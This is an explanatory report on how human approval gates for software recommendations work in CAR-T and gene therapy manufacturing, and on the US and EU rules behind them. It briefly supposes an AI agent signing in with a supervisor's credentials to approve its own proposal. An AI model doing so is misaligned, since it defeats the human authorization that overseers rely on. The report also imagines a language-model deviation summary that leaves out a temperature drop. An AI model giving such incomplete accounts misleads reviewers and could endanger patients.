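# Human authorization of automated decisions in cell and gene therapy manufacturing: how review gates are designed and validated

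## How a cell therapy is made and where decisions arise

Cell and gene therapies treat disease with living cells, with genetic material, or with cells that carry an added gene. Making them takes a long series of steps, many still manual, and a fair number of decisions. Software has begun to recommend some of those decisions, such as when to feed or harvest a culture and how to classify a departure from procedure. A review gate is a point in a process where an automated recommendation cannot take effect until an authorized person approves it.

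The requirements for a review gate depend on the decision being reviewed, and the decisions are easiest to see by following one batch. The best documented case is CAR-T therapy, a treatment for certain blood cancers. T cells are white blood cells that kill infected or abnormal cells. A chimeric antigen receptor (CAR) is an engineered protein that makes them bind to a chosen target on the cancer. Most approved products are autologous, meaning the plant makes each batch from one patient's cells to treat that same patient.

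### From collection to harvest

The process starts in a hospital with leukapheresis, in which a machine draws the patient's blood, keeps the white cells and returns the rest. Once the cells reach the plant, the work falls under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally backed rules for making medicines consistently and to specification. A specification is a set of tests with limits that a material or product must meet, and the collected cells can have their own. The US medicines regulator's guidance, FDA's *Considerations for Development of Chimeric Antigen Receptor T Cell Products* (2024), suggests a minimum cell number, a minimum viability (the share of cells alive) and a minimum percentage of T cells. The paediatric programme in *Locally manufactured point-of-care CD19 chimeric antigen receptor T-cell therapy* aimed for 2 billion T cells per collection and set a minimum of 0.6 billion.

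Here is the first real choice. If a collection comes in at 0.5 billion, somebody has to decide whether to ask a sick patient for another one or to start anyway. The floor depends partly on the protocol. At University College London, according to Dias, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *CAR-T cell manufacturing landscape*, activating 25 million T cells is enough to reach a dose consistently within seven days. (That figure counts cells entering the process and the other counts cells collected, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

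How well a patient's T cells multiply matters as well as their number. *Impaired ex vivo T-cell expansion before leukapheresis is associated with out-of-specification tisagenlecleucel* followed 27 patients due to receive a commercial CAR-T product. Of the 21 whose cells could be evaluated, six had T cells that multiplied poorly in a test before collection. All four patients whose product later missed specification were among those six. A rule that turned away every patient with poorly multiplying cells would also have turned away the other two, who did not have that outcome. Four cases are far too few to set a threshold, so for now the decision to turn a patient away looks like a matter for judgement.

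Operators next separate the T cells from the other cells, usually with magnetic beads. Other white cells can slow T cell growth, and a leukaemia cell that picks up the new gene by accident can lead to a relapse. Antibodies then activate the T cells by imitating the contact that normally sets off an immune response.

The next step is gene transfer, in which most processes use a viral vector, a virus modified to deliver a gene, to carry the CAR gene into the cells. Too little vector leaves few cells with the receptor, while too much puts extra copies of the gene into each cell, and every insertion carries some risk of disturbing a gene linked to cancer. Manufacturers usually fix the amount of vector per cell in advance, which leaves little discretion, but someone still has to thaw vials of varying strength and dilute them correctly.

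Staff have to use judgement again during expansion, when the cells multiply in nutrient medium. This is the longest step, taking 7 to 14 days in a standard process, according to Judd, Heffernan and Segura Gally (2026) in *Closing The Loop*. Staff take samples, count the cells and decide whether to add medium or replace it. Dias and colleagues point out that even on the CliniMACS Prodigy, a closed machine that automates most of the steps described so far, the operator has to program medium exchanges to match the cells' growth rate.

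Someone then has to decide when to harvest the cells. According to the FDA guidance, test results during the process can guide this decision, as well as when to change the medium. In *Feasibility and outcomes of decentralized point-of-care CD19 CAR T cell*, a report from a Thai hospital that used the Prodigy, runs lasted 8 to 12 days, depending on growth and when the culture reached the target dose.

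Waiting another day gives more cells, but not necessarily better ones. Dias and colleagues cite an experiment in which cells harvested between days 3 and 5 were less differentiated, and more active in laboratory tests, than cells from the usual nine-day culture. Less differentiated cells tend to persist longer in the patient. A longer culture also gives any contaminating microbe more time to grow. So if the count is just short of target on day 8, there are decent arguments both for waiting and for harvesting, which cannot be undone.

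### Formulation, testing and release

After harvest, operators wash the cells and suspend them in the solution that the patient will receive, a step called formulation. A fresh product has a short shelf life. Freezing allows more time for testing and scheduling, and the FDA generally recommends it when a central plant ships to hospitals. Operators have limited time to start freezing, because the usual protective chemical harms the cells if they sit in it too long beforehand. Most centres still do this part by hand.

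The laboratory tests the product for its critical quality attributes, which are measurable properties, such as viability or potency, that must stay within limits for the product to be safe and effective. For CAR-T cells, these include the number of living cells, the share that carry the receptor, the number of gene copies per cell, the ability to kill target cells, and freedom from microbes and leftover beads. Sterility testing is slow. Dias and colleagues report that culture-based methods take 10 to 15 days and that even faster instruments take about a week. One genetic test takes three hours, but the extra sample handling can introduce contamination.

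The last decision is whether to release the batch. A reviewer checks the batch record, which shows dates and times, quantities and lot numbers of materials, and who performed each significant step. The reviewer also looks for deviations, which are unplanned departures from the approved process or test methods, and assesses whether any of them harmed the product. A deviation is different from an out-of-specification result. Cells may still pass every test after a pump stops for an hour, and a batch made exactly to procedure can fail on cell count. By law, a Qualified Person makes the final decision in the EU and UK, and the quality unit makes it in the US.

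*Streamlining the Vein-to-Vein Process* (Patel, Koliwer and Shah, 2025) estimates that each dose takes up to 50 manual steps and about 80 hours of labour. The article carries a disclaimer naming Cellares, a company that sells automated production. Dias and colleagues quote over 200 hours per batch from an earlier cost analysis. The higher figure includes quality assurance, laboratory testing and logistics, which probably explains much of the gap. Most manual steps carry out decisions already made, and the handful of choices described above are a small part of the work.

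### Why these choices are unusual

The European Commission's *Guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice specific to Advanced Therapy Medicinal Products* (2017) treat products from different starting materials as distinct batches. A plant that serves 500 patients a year (an illustrative number) therefore makes 500 batches, each with its own record, harvest decision and release. A maker of conventional drugs can spread the work of a careful review over thousands of doses, but here each review covers only one dose.

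Batches also differ before processing begins, and many go wrong. Manufacturing failures, in which no final product results, occur in 1% to 13% of cases, according to figures collected in *Peripheral Blood CD4/CD8 Ratio Predicts Out‐of‐Specification Products in Lisocabtagene Maraleucel Manufacturing*. Some groups do worse. *Impact of cellular composition and T‐cell senescence of mononuclear cell concentrates* covers 56 collections, of which 12 ended in termination and another 10 in an out-of-specification product. In 16 of those 22 cases the cells had not multiplied enough, one was a contamination, and the other five had inconclusive tests for mycoplasma, a type of small bacterium.

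Those reasons affect how many failures automation can prevent. *Industrializing CAR-T cell therapy* (Weltin, De Graaf and colleagues, 2026) uses failure rates of 10% for manual production, 3% for semi-automated and 1% for fully automated production in its cost model. The 1% is an assumption, and it is hard to reconcile with failures that came mostly from weak cells, because even a machine that handles every bag perfectly starts with the same cells. Software that adapted the culture to those cells might prevent some of these failures, which is one reason manufacturers want it and why it matters whether its advice is right.

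Manufacturers have little time and little material for testing. When the whole product is one dose, every test sample is taken from the patient's treatment. The European Commission accepts that manufacturers sometimes cannot run release tests on the finished product, and lets them rely on tests of intermediates or stronger process validation instead. It does not expect makers of autologous products to keep back a finished unit, although makers of other medicines do. It also allows release in stages, with a first certification based on the available results, so that the patient can receive the cells, and a final one when the remaining results arrive. If a sterility test fails after the patient has received the cells, the treating doctor has to deal with it.

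Deviations are handled under the same time pressure. In a talk reported in RAPS's *Expert offers advice for developing successful cell and gene therapy product quality*, John McShane, a manufacturing compliance consultant, said that in older drug manufacturing a company would assess a deviation's impact, establish its cause and sign it off before shipping. With cell therapies, he said, it may complete only the impact assessment. In that case, the product ships before an investigation can test the judgement of whoever classified the deviation.

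The patient may not get another chance at treatment. Patel and colleagues cite reports that roughly 20% of patients die while waiting for CAR-T therapy. For most medicines, a batch that misses specification is discarded, but for cell-based products the EU rules allow an exception where the patient would otherwise face an immediate and significant hazard. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on the use of out-of-specification batches* (2026), the manufacturer evaluates the risks, and the treating physician weighs them against the patient's condition before requesting the batch. Rejecting a product is therefore not automatically the cautious option, because a reviewer who rejects every doubtful batch will also harm patients.

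Manufacturers make gene therapy vectors ahead of time and in larger lots than therapies made from one patient's cells, whether the vector is an ingredient for CAR-T cells or is itself the medicine. The FDA expects manufacturers to test each lot for safety, identity, purity and biological activity, and recommends that they study how long the vector keeps in storage. A lot can usually stay in a freezer while staff resolve a disputed test result, and discarding it is expensive but does not waste any one patient's cells. However, a wrong decision to release a lot can affect every patient whose treatment uses it.

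### Approving an action or supervising a system

At a review gate, a recommendation is a software output that proposes an action, a classification or a value for a person to accept, change or reject. An authorization lets the recommendation through the gate. It is a recorded approval of that specific recommendation by a named person with the required role.

In an invented harvest example, the software reads the cell count on the morning of day 8 and proposes harvesting at two in the afternoon. A gate keeps the pump that empties the culture vessel locked until the responsible person approves that proposal for that batch. If a second count arrives at noon and the software changes its proposal to the next morning, the earlier approval does not carry over, and the person has to review the new proposal.

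This differs from the way operators use a Prodigy today. An operator who programs a medium exchange has already made the decision and the machine only carries it out, so there is no recommendation to review.

Calling both authorization and supervision "human oversight" hides the difference between them. Under supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Judd and colleagues describe a newer class of "SMART" bioreactors, which adjust the culture in real time using sensor readings and predictive software instead of following a fixed schedule for feeding and harvest. Someone may well be watching the screen, and may have approved the operating limits weeks earlier, but does not authorize each feed.

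The difference is clearest when nobody responds, because a supervised action goes ahead while a gated one waits. Waiting is not always safe with living cells, since a culture keeps using up its medium. Delaying a feed for six hours to get a signature could damage a batch as surely as a wrong feed would. A release decision on a frozen product can wait six hours without harming the cells, although the patient also has to wait.

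## What automated systems recommend in these plants

Most of the automation now running in cell therapy plants acts directly, without making a recommendation that a review gate could hold. It either follows a fixed sequence of steps or adjusts pumps and gases to keep a measurement near its target. Recommendations come from newer software, namely predictive models that can forecast when a culture will have enough cells and language models that can draft a record or propose how serious a deviation is. The best-documented predictive models are still research demonstrations, and the language model uses recorded by the EU mostly involve regulatory paperwork.

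### Fixed sequences

The CliniMACS Prodigy runs largely to a timetable. In *CliniMACS Prodigy Manufacturing of Switchable, AND-Gate CAR T Cells*, the programme began on day 0 with 50 million T cells and an activating reagent. The vector was added on day 1, followed by two hours of spinning to bring it into contact with the cells. The cells were washed on day 3, given 50 mL of extra medium on day 5 and harvested on day 7. As published, none of these steps depended on how well the cells were growing.

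As with programmed medium exchanges, the software makes no recommendations, but staff can change the programme between runs. *Automated GMP-compatible production of universal CAR Tregs for organ-targeted tolerance induction* describes a Prodigy programme adapted for regulatory T cells, which restrain immune responses. On day 8 the cells received a second dose of activating reagent, at 130% of the standard amount in one run and 65% in another.

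The programme therefore needs approval before the batch starts. For *Emerging Vulnerabilities and Risks in Therapy Manufacture*, Bicudo and Brass (2024) interviewed 64 people about automation in this field. One of them, from the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany, warned that if you program the process wrong, "you will have an error every single time". Somebody has to catch such a mistake when approving the programme, because every later batch will repeat it. None of the 45 people who answered the researchers' survey thought automation made manufacturing riskier, although those who worked for equipment makers were the most confident.

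Licensed production already uses fixed sequences. Miltenyi Biotec (2025), which makes the Prodigy, announced that it would supply the machines for Aucatzyl, an approved CAR-T product. According to the FDA, the developer, Autolus, makes Aucatzyl from patients' own cells at its Nucleus plant.

Some evidence suggests that the Prodigy helps products reach the target dose. In *A comparison of two manufacturing methods in the phase I COBALT study*, four of five products made on the machine reached it, compared with two of five made by hand. The two processes also used different growth factors, and only the Prodigy process selected the T cells first, so the machine may not account for the whole difference. The sample was also very small.

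The Prodigy and Lonza's Cocoon are closed machines that each make one patient's batch at a time. The Prodigy's 250 mL chamber holds up to 5 billion cells. The Cocoon, which is built around a single-use cassette, yields about 2.3 billion cells over a 10-day cycle, according to *A proposal of good manufacturing practices (GMP) laboratory for CAR T-cell therapy*. Both still require some manual work. Judd and colleagues note that Prodigy users prepare the vector and add growth factors by hand.

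Cellares designed its Cell Shuttle to handle more patients at once. In Fierce Pharma's *Cellares' recent automated cell therapy wins have 'opened the biotech floodgates'*, chief executive Fabian Gerlinghaus described the machine as about the size of a delivery truck, with 20 instruments and capacity for 16 patients' material. Each patient's cells stay inside a disposable cartridge from loading to harvest, and the cartridge has its own modules for selecting, modifying and growing them (BioPharm International, 2025).

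The Cell Shuttle is at an earlier stage than the Prodigy. Cellares' *First Patients Dosed with Cabaletta Bio’s Rese-cel* announced the first two doses given to patients in a clinical trial of a CAR-T therapy for autoimmune disease. Both doses met their release specifications. Autolus Therapeutics (2026) is assessing whether the machine could complement its commercial plant. The business looks less settled than the technology, since *Cellares CEO seeks to 'resize' company after loss of 'large' cell therapy* (Kansteiner, 2026) reported in August that Cellares had lost a large customer.

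Gerlinghaus also said that automatically generated electronic records replace about 500 handwritten pages per patient. There appears to be no public account of who approves a step during a Cell Shuttle run, or of whether the software ever pauses for approval.

### Feedback control within preset limits

A feedback controller, like a thermostat, compares a sensor reading with a target and acts to close the gap. In *Scalable CAR-T production in a 2-litre perfusion stirred-tank bioreactor*, Springuel, Silva Couto and colleagues (2026) used controllers to hold pH at 7.35 ± 0.05 by adding a base or carbon dioxide. Other controllers held dissolved oxygen at 50% by changing the gas supply. In two runs the pH briefly fell below 7.25, and the system corrected it.

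This was a research study of three runs, all with cells from one healthy donor. Each run made enough cells for about 113 doses, because the process is meant for donor-derived therapies that treat many patients per batch. The researchers fixed the flow of fresh medium at one vessel volume a day. After day 4 this seemed to be more than the cells needed, and a controller could have reduced it.

The FACER, a bioreactor made by Aglaris, adjusts the flow of fresh medium according to the glucose level in the vessel, as Egan, Marí‐Buyé and colleagues (2025) describe in *A digital shadow of CAR T cell expansion in a perfusion bioreactor*. A sensor measures glucose every 10 seconds. The fresh medium contains about 25 millimoles of glucose per litre, and the target inside the vessel is usually 20. When the growing cells consume enough glucose to bring the level below the target, the controller raises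 the flow.

The controller responds both to changes in glucose and to how long the level stays off target. With the published settings, a fall of 1 millimole per litre raises the flow by about 0.2 vessel volumes a day, and each hour the level stays 1 millimole per litre below target adds roughly another 0.2.

During development, bubbles passing the sensor falsely lowered the glucose reading, and the controller was liable to respond by pumping in more medium, with no human review. The engineers filtered the signal and reduced the controller's response to sudden changes almost to zero, but some false readings still caused short bursts of flow.

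People can supervise such a controller but cannot approve each adjustment, because one run of just under five days produced more than 40,000 glucose readings.

### Models that predict or classify

A predictive model estimates something that staff have not measured yet, or cannot measure without disturbing the batch. Its output is a number or a label, which becomes a recommendation when the software attaches an action to it, such as harvesting at a certain hour. The review *Are we there yet?* lists decisions that such models could support, including how densely to seed the culture, how to feed it and how long to grow it.

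Some models apply before production starts. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Mononuclear Cell Collection Efficiency for CAR-T Manufacturing*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) used routine measurements taken from 206 patients before leukapheresis to predict how efficiently it would collect the white cells needed. They tested the model by repeatedly training it on nine-tenths of the patients and predicting the results for the rest. This guards against overfitting but does not show how the model would perform at another hospital.

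Other models classify images. *Future Directions and Priorities for Cellular Therapy in Sarcoma* describes work by Zhang and colleagues, who assembled 500 images of CAR-T cells and built a model to identify them. The model's reported accuracy is 99.63% on a public dataset, which is weak evidence of how well it would identify cells in images from a production run. To select cells, a system would also need a rule for which ones to keep and a device to separate them, and the person approving its output would want to know which cells it had discarded.

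The EU project AIDPATH aimed to bring AI-guided CAR-T production into hospitals. Its original concept, described in *Toward Rapid, Widely Available Autologous CAR-T Cell Therapy*, was a platform that would make cells autonomously and "mostly independent of highly trained personnel". The published results are more modest. *A data management system for precision medicine* describes software that links a patient's hospital records with production data stored under a pseudonym. If someone develops a tool that works out the desired product from the patient's clinical data and adapts production to match, the software could support it.

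AIDPATH funding also supported the study by Egan and colleagues, whose model forecasts cell numbers in the FACER. The model deserves a full account because the harvest decision it would inform is so hard to reverse.

### A harvest forecast from start to finish

Cells in the FACER settle on a membrane. Counting them requires stirring them up and taking a sample, which can disturb growth and risks contamination. The model instead estimates the number from the starting cell count, the glucose and lactate readings, and the flow of medium.

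The reasoning is fairly simple. If the controller keeps glucose steady, the cells must be consuming it as fast as the flow supplies it. The rate of growth then follows:

New cells per mL per day = cells produced per unit of glucose × flow × (glucose in fresh medium − glucose in the vessel)

In the runs used to fit the model, the cultures produced an average of about 0.26 new cells per picomole of glucose. At a flow of one vessel volume a day and a glucose difference of 5 millimoles per litre, the published averages would give about 1.3 million new cells per millilitre per day (an illustrative calculation).

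To forecast, the model also needs a growth curve. With the signs simplified, it is:

X(t) = X₀ × (1 + a × m × t)^(1/a)

Here X₀ is the starting concentration, t is the time since growth began, m is the maximum growth rate and a sets how quickly growth slows. Growth is linear when a is 1 and becomes exponential as a approaches zero. The model fits the curve to the readings so far and extends it to estimate when the culture will reach a chosen concentration. Because its equations are based on how cells grow and only a few values are estimated from data, it needs far fewer batches than a typical machine-learning model.

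The researchers still had only six runs, five with T cells from healthy donors and one with CAR-T cells from a patient. They fitted the model to the patient run and four of the donor runs, using the complete readings and the final cell counts. They kept the fifth donor run for testing because a mechanical fault had stopped the flow and the glucose and lactate readings for about half a day.

For the test, the researchers replayed the readings as if they were arriving live. The model could not reliably estimate all its values from a partial run, so the researchers fixed two of them, the delay before growth and the number of cells produced per unit of glucose, at the averages from the five fitted runs. The number of cells per unit of glucose varied from 0.21 to 0.31 between runs, so using the average can misjudge growth by up to about a quarter for some donors.

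With 1.5 days of readings, the forecast missed the final concentration by over 70% in two of the six runs. With at least 2.5 days of readings, every forecast was within 30%, and the average error was 13% for forecasts up to 2.5 days ahead.

Five of the six runs behind the 13% error had already helped set the averages, although the test hid their later readings, so the figure is not really an error on unseen batches. Only the run with the fault was new to the model, and its error was under 30%. The model correctly forecast that this batch would grow denser than any of the other five, which is encouraging but is a result from only one batch.

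The stated uncertainty is a bigger problem for a reviewer, because the true final count often fell outside the range the model gave with its forecast. Egan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the ranges as minimum estimates of the uncertainty. An operator who saw a narrow range would have good reason to trust the forecast too much.

Among the five fitted runs, the estimated time to reach 10 million cells per millilitre ranged from 2.6 to 5.4 days, so a single fixed harvest day would suit some patients badly. In the first run, a 13% error at that concentration equals about nine hours of growth (again an illustrative calculation), and harvesting that early could leave a patient short of the target dose. The researchers suggest that the forecast could instead set the time for a confirmatory sample, which seems safer because the operator would then have a real count before harvesting.

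The operator would also need other information, because a culture could reach its forecast number and still be a poor product. The forecast covers all T cells, including those without the CAR, and does not show how differentiated they are.

Egan and colleagues call the model a "digital shadow" because it receives data from the bioreactor but, unlike a digital twin, cannot send commands back. *Are we there yet?* calls the same model a digital twin. The difference matters when deciding whether the model needs a gate. The researchers intend it as an advisory tool for a human operator. Nobody harvested a batch on its advice in the study, so there was no approval step to describe. Four of the study's authors work for the FACER's maker.

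### Language models that draft and assess

A language model produces text piece by piece, using any documents the user supplies and patterns learned from a very large body of writing. If a pump stopped for an hour, for example, the model might receive the operator's note, the alarm log, the procedure and earlier deviations, and return a summary that proposes classing the event as minor. In this hypothetical case, the proposed classification would be a full recommendation.

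The reviewer has to check the summary of events as well as the class. If the summary leaves out a temperature drop during the same hour, "minor" may look reasonable, and a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission.

Companies told the European Medicines Agency that they use or are exploring generative AI to help draft regulatory submissions and technical documentation, or to answer queries (*2025 AI Observatory report*, 2026). This is the most relevant entry in the report, but it does not mention batch records or deviations, or who checks the drafts. In 2025, Patel and colleagues still listed AI that predicts deviations and suggests corrective measures as a future development. For batch records, however, ordinary software can copy times, volumes and lot numbers straight from the instruments.

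Poor access to data could limit these tools as much as the models' own weaknesses do. Patel and colleagues report that most makers of these therapies use separate systems for production records, laboratory results and patient scheduling. Many standard instruments cannot connect to these systems, so staff transfer some data by hand. A language model asked about the stopped pump can use only the records that someone has made available to it. Draft EU rules would exclude language models from critical GMP tasks.

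### What companies have discussed with EU regulators

The European Medicines Agency's report also lists manufacturing uses that companies have raised in meetings and surveys. Between 2023 and 2025, the agency's discussions on process models included AI in CAR-T manufacturing and a platform for choosing cell donors. They also included image software that counts microcarriers, the small beads on which some cells grow, and estimates how much of the beads' surface the cells cover.

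Separate entries describe models that automate the assessment of cells for an inherited eye disease and for acute heart disease. Others cover automated visual inspection, predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and estimating shelf life without long-term stability data. A 2025 entry describes sterile-area robots that use deep learning to recognise objects.

These uses would need different approvals. A donor-selection model recommends whose cells to use, and a person can reasonably review each recommendation. Bead counting produces a measurement that is hard for a reviewer to check without seeing the image. A robot that recognises a vial and picks it up acts before anyone could respond.

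The list is better evidence of what companies are interested in than of what they have installed. Most entries are a sentence or two long and omit the tool's name. They do not specify who approves the output, and a discussion with the agency does not mean that a product made this way is licensed.

One topic on the list is how to classify a model's use as low risk with low regulatory impact. Egan and colleagues argue that their own model qualifies under the EU's AI Act because it performs a narrow task and improves the result of a "previously completed human activity", namely choosing when to harvest. The second claim is hard to accept because the forecast is meant to arrive before the operator makes that choice.

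## Decisions that existing law reserves to people

Drug law in the US and the EU requires people to make certain decisions, whatever software a plant uses. These are mainly approving procedures and specifications, reviewing the batch record and releasing the batch. A review gate is one way to make sure that a person approves them. For harvest timing, the plant has to follow its approved process, but the law lets the company decide which employee chooses the hour, so a gate at that point is largely optional.

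### The US quality unit

The federal regulation *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR) requires every US drug manufacturer to have a quality unit, a group that can approve or reject materials, procedures and batches independently of the production staff. The unit's authority covers incoming components, finished products and the materials in between, so it can reject a culture that is still growing. The unit can also approve or reject products that another company makes under contract.

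The quality unit also has to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. A hypothetical rule such as "harvest when the forecast reaches 2 billion cells" would almost certainly count as such a procedure, so the unit would have to approve the rule even if a production supervisor approves each harvest.

eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the quality unit to review and approve all production and control records before the company releases a batch. If a batch fails a specification or the records show an unexplained discrepancy, the company must investigate thoroughly, check other batches that the same problem may have affected, and record its conclusions. It must do so even if software labels the discrepancy "minor".

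The regulation requires an investigation even if the batch has already shipped, and sets no deadline for completing it. This may allow the practice that McShane described, in which a cell therapy ships once the company has assessed a deviation's impact. However, under § 211.22 the quality unit must make sure that any errors "have been fully investigated", which is harder to show for a batch that shipped before the investigation was finished.

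These rules apply to cell and gene therapies in stages. According to RAPS's report of McShane's talk, products for Phase 1 trials, the first tests in people, are exempt from the regulations, but some GMP duties remain, including written policies and controlled equipment. Most of the rules apply in Phase 2, with exceptions such as process validation (showing that the process consistently gives the intended product). All of them apply from Phase 3. The formal duties are therefore lightest in early trials, which are a natural place to try out a new model.

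McShane added that some companies do not give their quality staff real power to decide. A review gate would not help much at such a company, because the approver could not comfortably say no.

### When a machine can replace the second person

US rules require two people for some manufacturing steps, one to perform the step and another to check it. Under eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, automated equipment can satisfy this requirement if one person checks that it performed the operation properly. The provision covers adding components to a batch, calculating yields, cleaning and maintaining equipment, and the batch record entry that identifies who performed and checked each significant step. For example, if a machine adds a component to the culture, one operator can verify the addition where the plant would otherwise need two people.

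FDA added this provision in its *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008). After comments from industry, it changed the wording to make clear that a person did not have to repeat all the machine's calculations by hand. According to the trade publication R&D World, the agency declined to extend the provision to laboratory data.

Long before that, FDA's policy guide *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1982) accepted computers that performed, supervised or checked steps. The manufacturer had to document and validate the program, and to record specific checks at the first step, the last step and any branching step. It also had to show that the computer examined the same conditions a human would, at least as accurately. That would be hard to show for the FACER bioreactor's harvest forecast, because the model only estimates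 the number of cells, which an operator would count.

Under section 211.68, equipment cannot take over the quality unit's work, because record review and batch release are not on the section's list of permitted uses. Manufacturers must also check their computer systems' inputs and outputs for accuracy. The required amount of checking depends on how complex and reliable the system is, so a new model with a record of only six batches would need a lot of it.

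### Certification by a Qualified Person

In the EU, a Qualified Person (QP) must certify each batch before release. Every EU site that makes cell or gene therapies must have at least one QP, although sites can share one.

The detailed rules are in Part IV of EudraLex Volume 4, the EU's collection of GMP guidance. Part IV is the European Commission's separate guideline for advanced therapies, the EU's term for gene therapies, cell therapies and engineered tissues. The rest of Volume 4 applies to these products only where Part IV refers to it, so it is unclear whether the draft Annex 22 on AI will apply to them.

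Release has three steps. First, the materials, manufacturing steps and test results are checked for compliance with the product's authorisation, which for autologous products includes confirming that the cells came from the patient who will receive them. The QP is responsible for these checks but may delegate them to trained staff or third parties. Second, the QP certifies the batch and records the certification in a register, which the authorities must be able to consult for at least five years. Third, the site gives the batch its release status. In a clinical trial, the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) must also release the batch after the QP has certified it.

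Part IV requires safeguards to prevent the release of uncertified batches. These can be physical, such as separate storage and labels, or electronic. An electronic safeguard works much like a review gate, except that it requires approval of a whole batch rather than authorization of one software recommendation.

A QP may certify a batch that had an unexpected deviation if the product meets its specification and an in-depth assessment supports the conclusion that the deviation did no harm. However, the checks before certification include confirming that all investigations related to the batch are complete. This requirement looks stricter than the American practice McShane described. Staged release eases it somewhat for products with a short shelf life, and designated staff can review the records and available results to prepare the QP's initial certification.

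The European Commission calls batch certification a fundamental requirement for all medicines, including those made on automated equipment. A CE mark shows that equipment complies with EU device rules, but it does not prove that the equipment suits a particular process. The supplier must give the manufacturer enough information to fully understand how the equipment works. That could be difficult for a machine-learning model, especially if the supplier treats the model's design as a trade secret.

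### When a batch fails specification

A Qualified Person (QP) cannot certify a batch that fails its specification. An EU exception allows such a batch to be supplied without certification to a patient facing an immediate and significant hazard. The manufacturer evaluates the risks, and the treating physician decides whether to request the batch. The manufacturer must record the physician's acceptance.

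According to EMA, the QP cannot certify an out-of-specification batch but must still make sure that the usual verifications have taken place. The company must tell the treating physician as soon as it detects the failure, and must inform the authority that supervises the manufacturing site within 48 hours of supplying the batch. Every six months, it must send EMA a review comparing such batches with those that met specification. Patients should receive an explanation in plain language, and no information document can transfer the manufacturer's responsibilities to them.

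These rules date from 2019. According to GMP Publishing, a specialist publisher, the 2026 revision clarified the roles and reporting duties without changing the principles. The exception also covers clinical trials. According to the Dutch research oversight committee, CCMO, both the manufacturer and the research physician must then assess the benefit-risk balance as positive.

In at least one US case, the FDA was involved before a manufacturer supplied out-of-specification doses, whereas the EU procedure requires notification afterwards. *How to handle possibly lifesaving OOS batches of ATMP* describes CAR-T batches made by Novartis that missed specification because of cell variability and the number of inactive cells. Some physicians still wanted them for patients with severe lymphoma. Novartis consulted the FDA and supplied the doses free of charge under a compassionate use programme, which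 gives patients access to treatments outside normal approval.

Software that lets the QP only certify or reject a batch has no proper route for a batch that a physician has requested under the exception. Software that automatically discarded failed batches would be worse, because the cells could be gone before the physician heard about them.

### Hospitals and other local sites

Some hospitals make advanced therapies for their own patients without a marketing authorisation, under an EU rule called the hospital exemption. They must meet quality standards equivalent to those for authorised products.

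Companies can also have an authorised or trial product made at several sites close to patients. Part IV requires a central site in the EU to oversee the others and audit how they certify and release batches. A QP established in the EU is ultimately responsible for certification but can rely on information from trained staff at the local sites. If a deviation occurs at a local site, a responsible person must assess its impact and approve the deviation in writing, involving the QP as appropriate. The central site must be notified immediately. *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* mentions remote and retrospective certification among the QP topics in planned revisions.

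Under UK rules that took effect on 23 July 2025, one licence can cover a control site and many local sites, possibly hundreds. Francis Galaway, an assessor at the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), explains the rules in *Decentralized and distributed advanced therapy manufacturing* (Cell & Gene Therapy Insights, 2025). A point-of-care licence covers products that must be made at or near the place of use, typically because the product or its starting material lasts less than an hour. Galaway does not think cell and gene therapies can clearly meet that test yet. The other licence covers modular units, which a company can place in hospitals, and seems a better fit for treatments such as CAR-T.

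The MHRA will rely mainly on the control site and its QP instead of inspecting every local site. The QP may have to certify batches made elsewhere for immediate use. Galaway expects these products to depend more on checks during manufacturing and on some tests completed afterwards. A QP certifying a batch remotely knows it only through its data, so an omission in a software summary could lead directly to a wrong certification.

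The EU has replaced its main pharmaceutical laws, but the QP's role seems likely to continue. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649 were published on 3 December 2026 and enter into force on 23 December, and that most provisions apply from December 2028. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* notes that the reform does not explicitly address GMP. The reform moves the conditions for qualifying as a QP to an annex without making them much easier to meet.

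The changes for hospitals are larger. The agreed text keeps the hospital exemption, generally for use within one member state, according to HLC's *CTGTs face increased competition by hospital exemption in Europe*. The text also lets member states approve cross-border exchanges under strict conditions and requires reporting on product use and patient outcomes. An EMA presentation lists decentralised manufacturing among the new framework's features.

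### What makes an electronic signature valid

Most plants that use a review gate will want reviewers to approve recommendations electronically. In the US, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), usually called Part 11, applies to these approvals when they are part of a record that FDA regulations require, such as a batch record.

Software cannot sign records under Part 11, because each signature must belong to one individual whose identity the company has verified. The signed record must show the person's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The company must also link the signature to the record so that nobody can copy or move it to another record by ordinary means.

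An electronic signature that does not use biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user name and password. Only its owner may use it, and controls must ensure that nobody else can use it without another person's help. If an AI agent logged in with a supervisor's credentials and approved its own proposal, the signature would not comply, even if the proposal was good.

When a person signs several times in one continuous session, Part 11 requires both signature components for the first signature but only one for each later signature. A reviewer could therefore approve 20 recommendations by typing a password 20 times, and all the signatures would be valid even if the reviewer had read none of the recommendations.

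The system must keep a time-stamped audit trail and check that each user has authority to sign. Where appropriate, it must also enforce the order of steps, though how it does this is a matter of gate design.

The EU counterpart is Annex 11 of the GMP guide, on computerised systems. Under the 2011 version, an electronic signature should have the same effect within the company as a handwritten one, remain permanently linked to its record, and include the date and time. A computer system that records batch certification should allow only a QP to certify and should identify that person through an electronic signature. These provisions are much less detailed than those in Part 11.

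Annex 11 does not automatically apply to advanced therapies, because Part IV is separate from the rest of Volume 4. Part IV itself requires computer access to be limited to authorised people, through methods such as passwords, pass cards or biometrics. More critical systems need stronger controls.

Regulators are revising both Annex 11 and Part IV. In July 2025, inspectors released a draft of Annex 11 for comment that would strengthen the controls on electronic signatures (*Annex 11 Draft*, 2025). By mid-2026, according to GMP Publishing, the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but had not yet reviewed them in detail. The review of comments on Part IV was complete.

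### The Purolea warning letter

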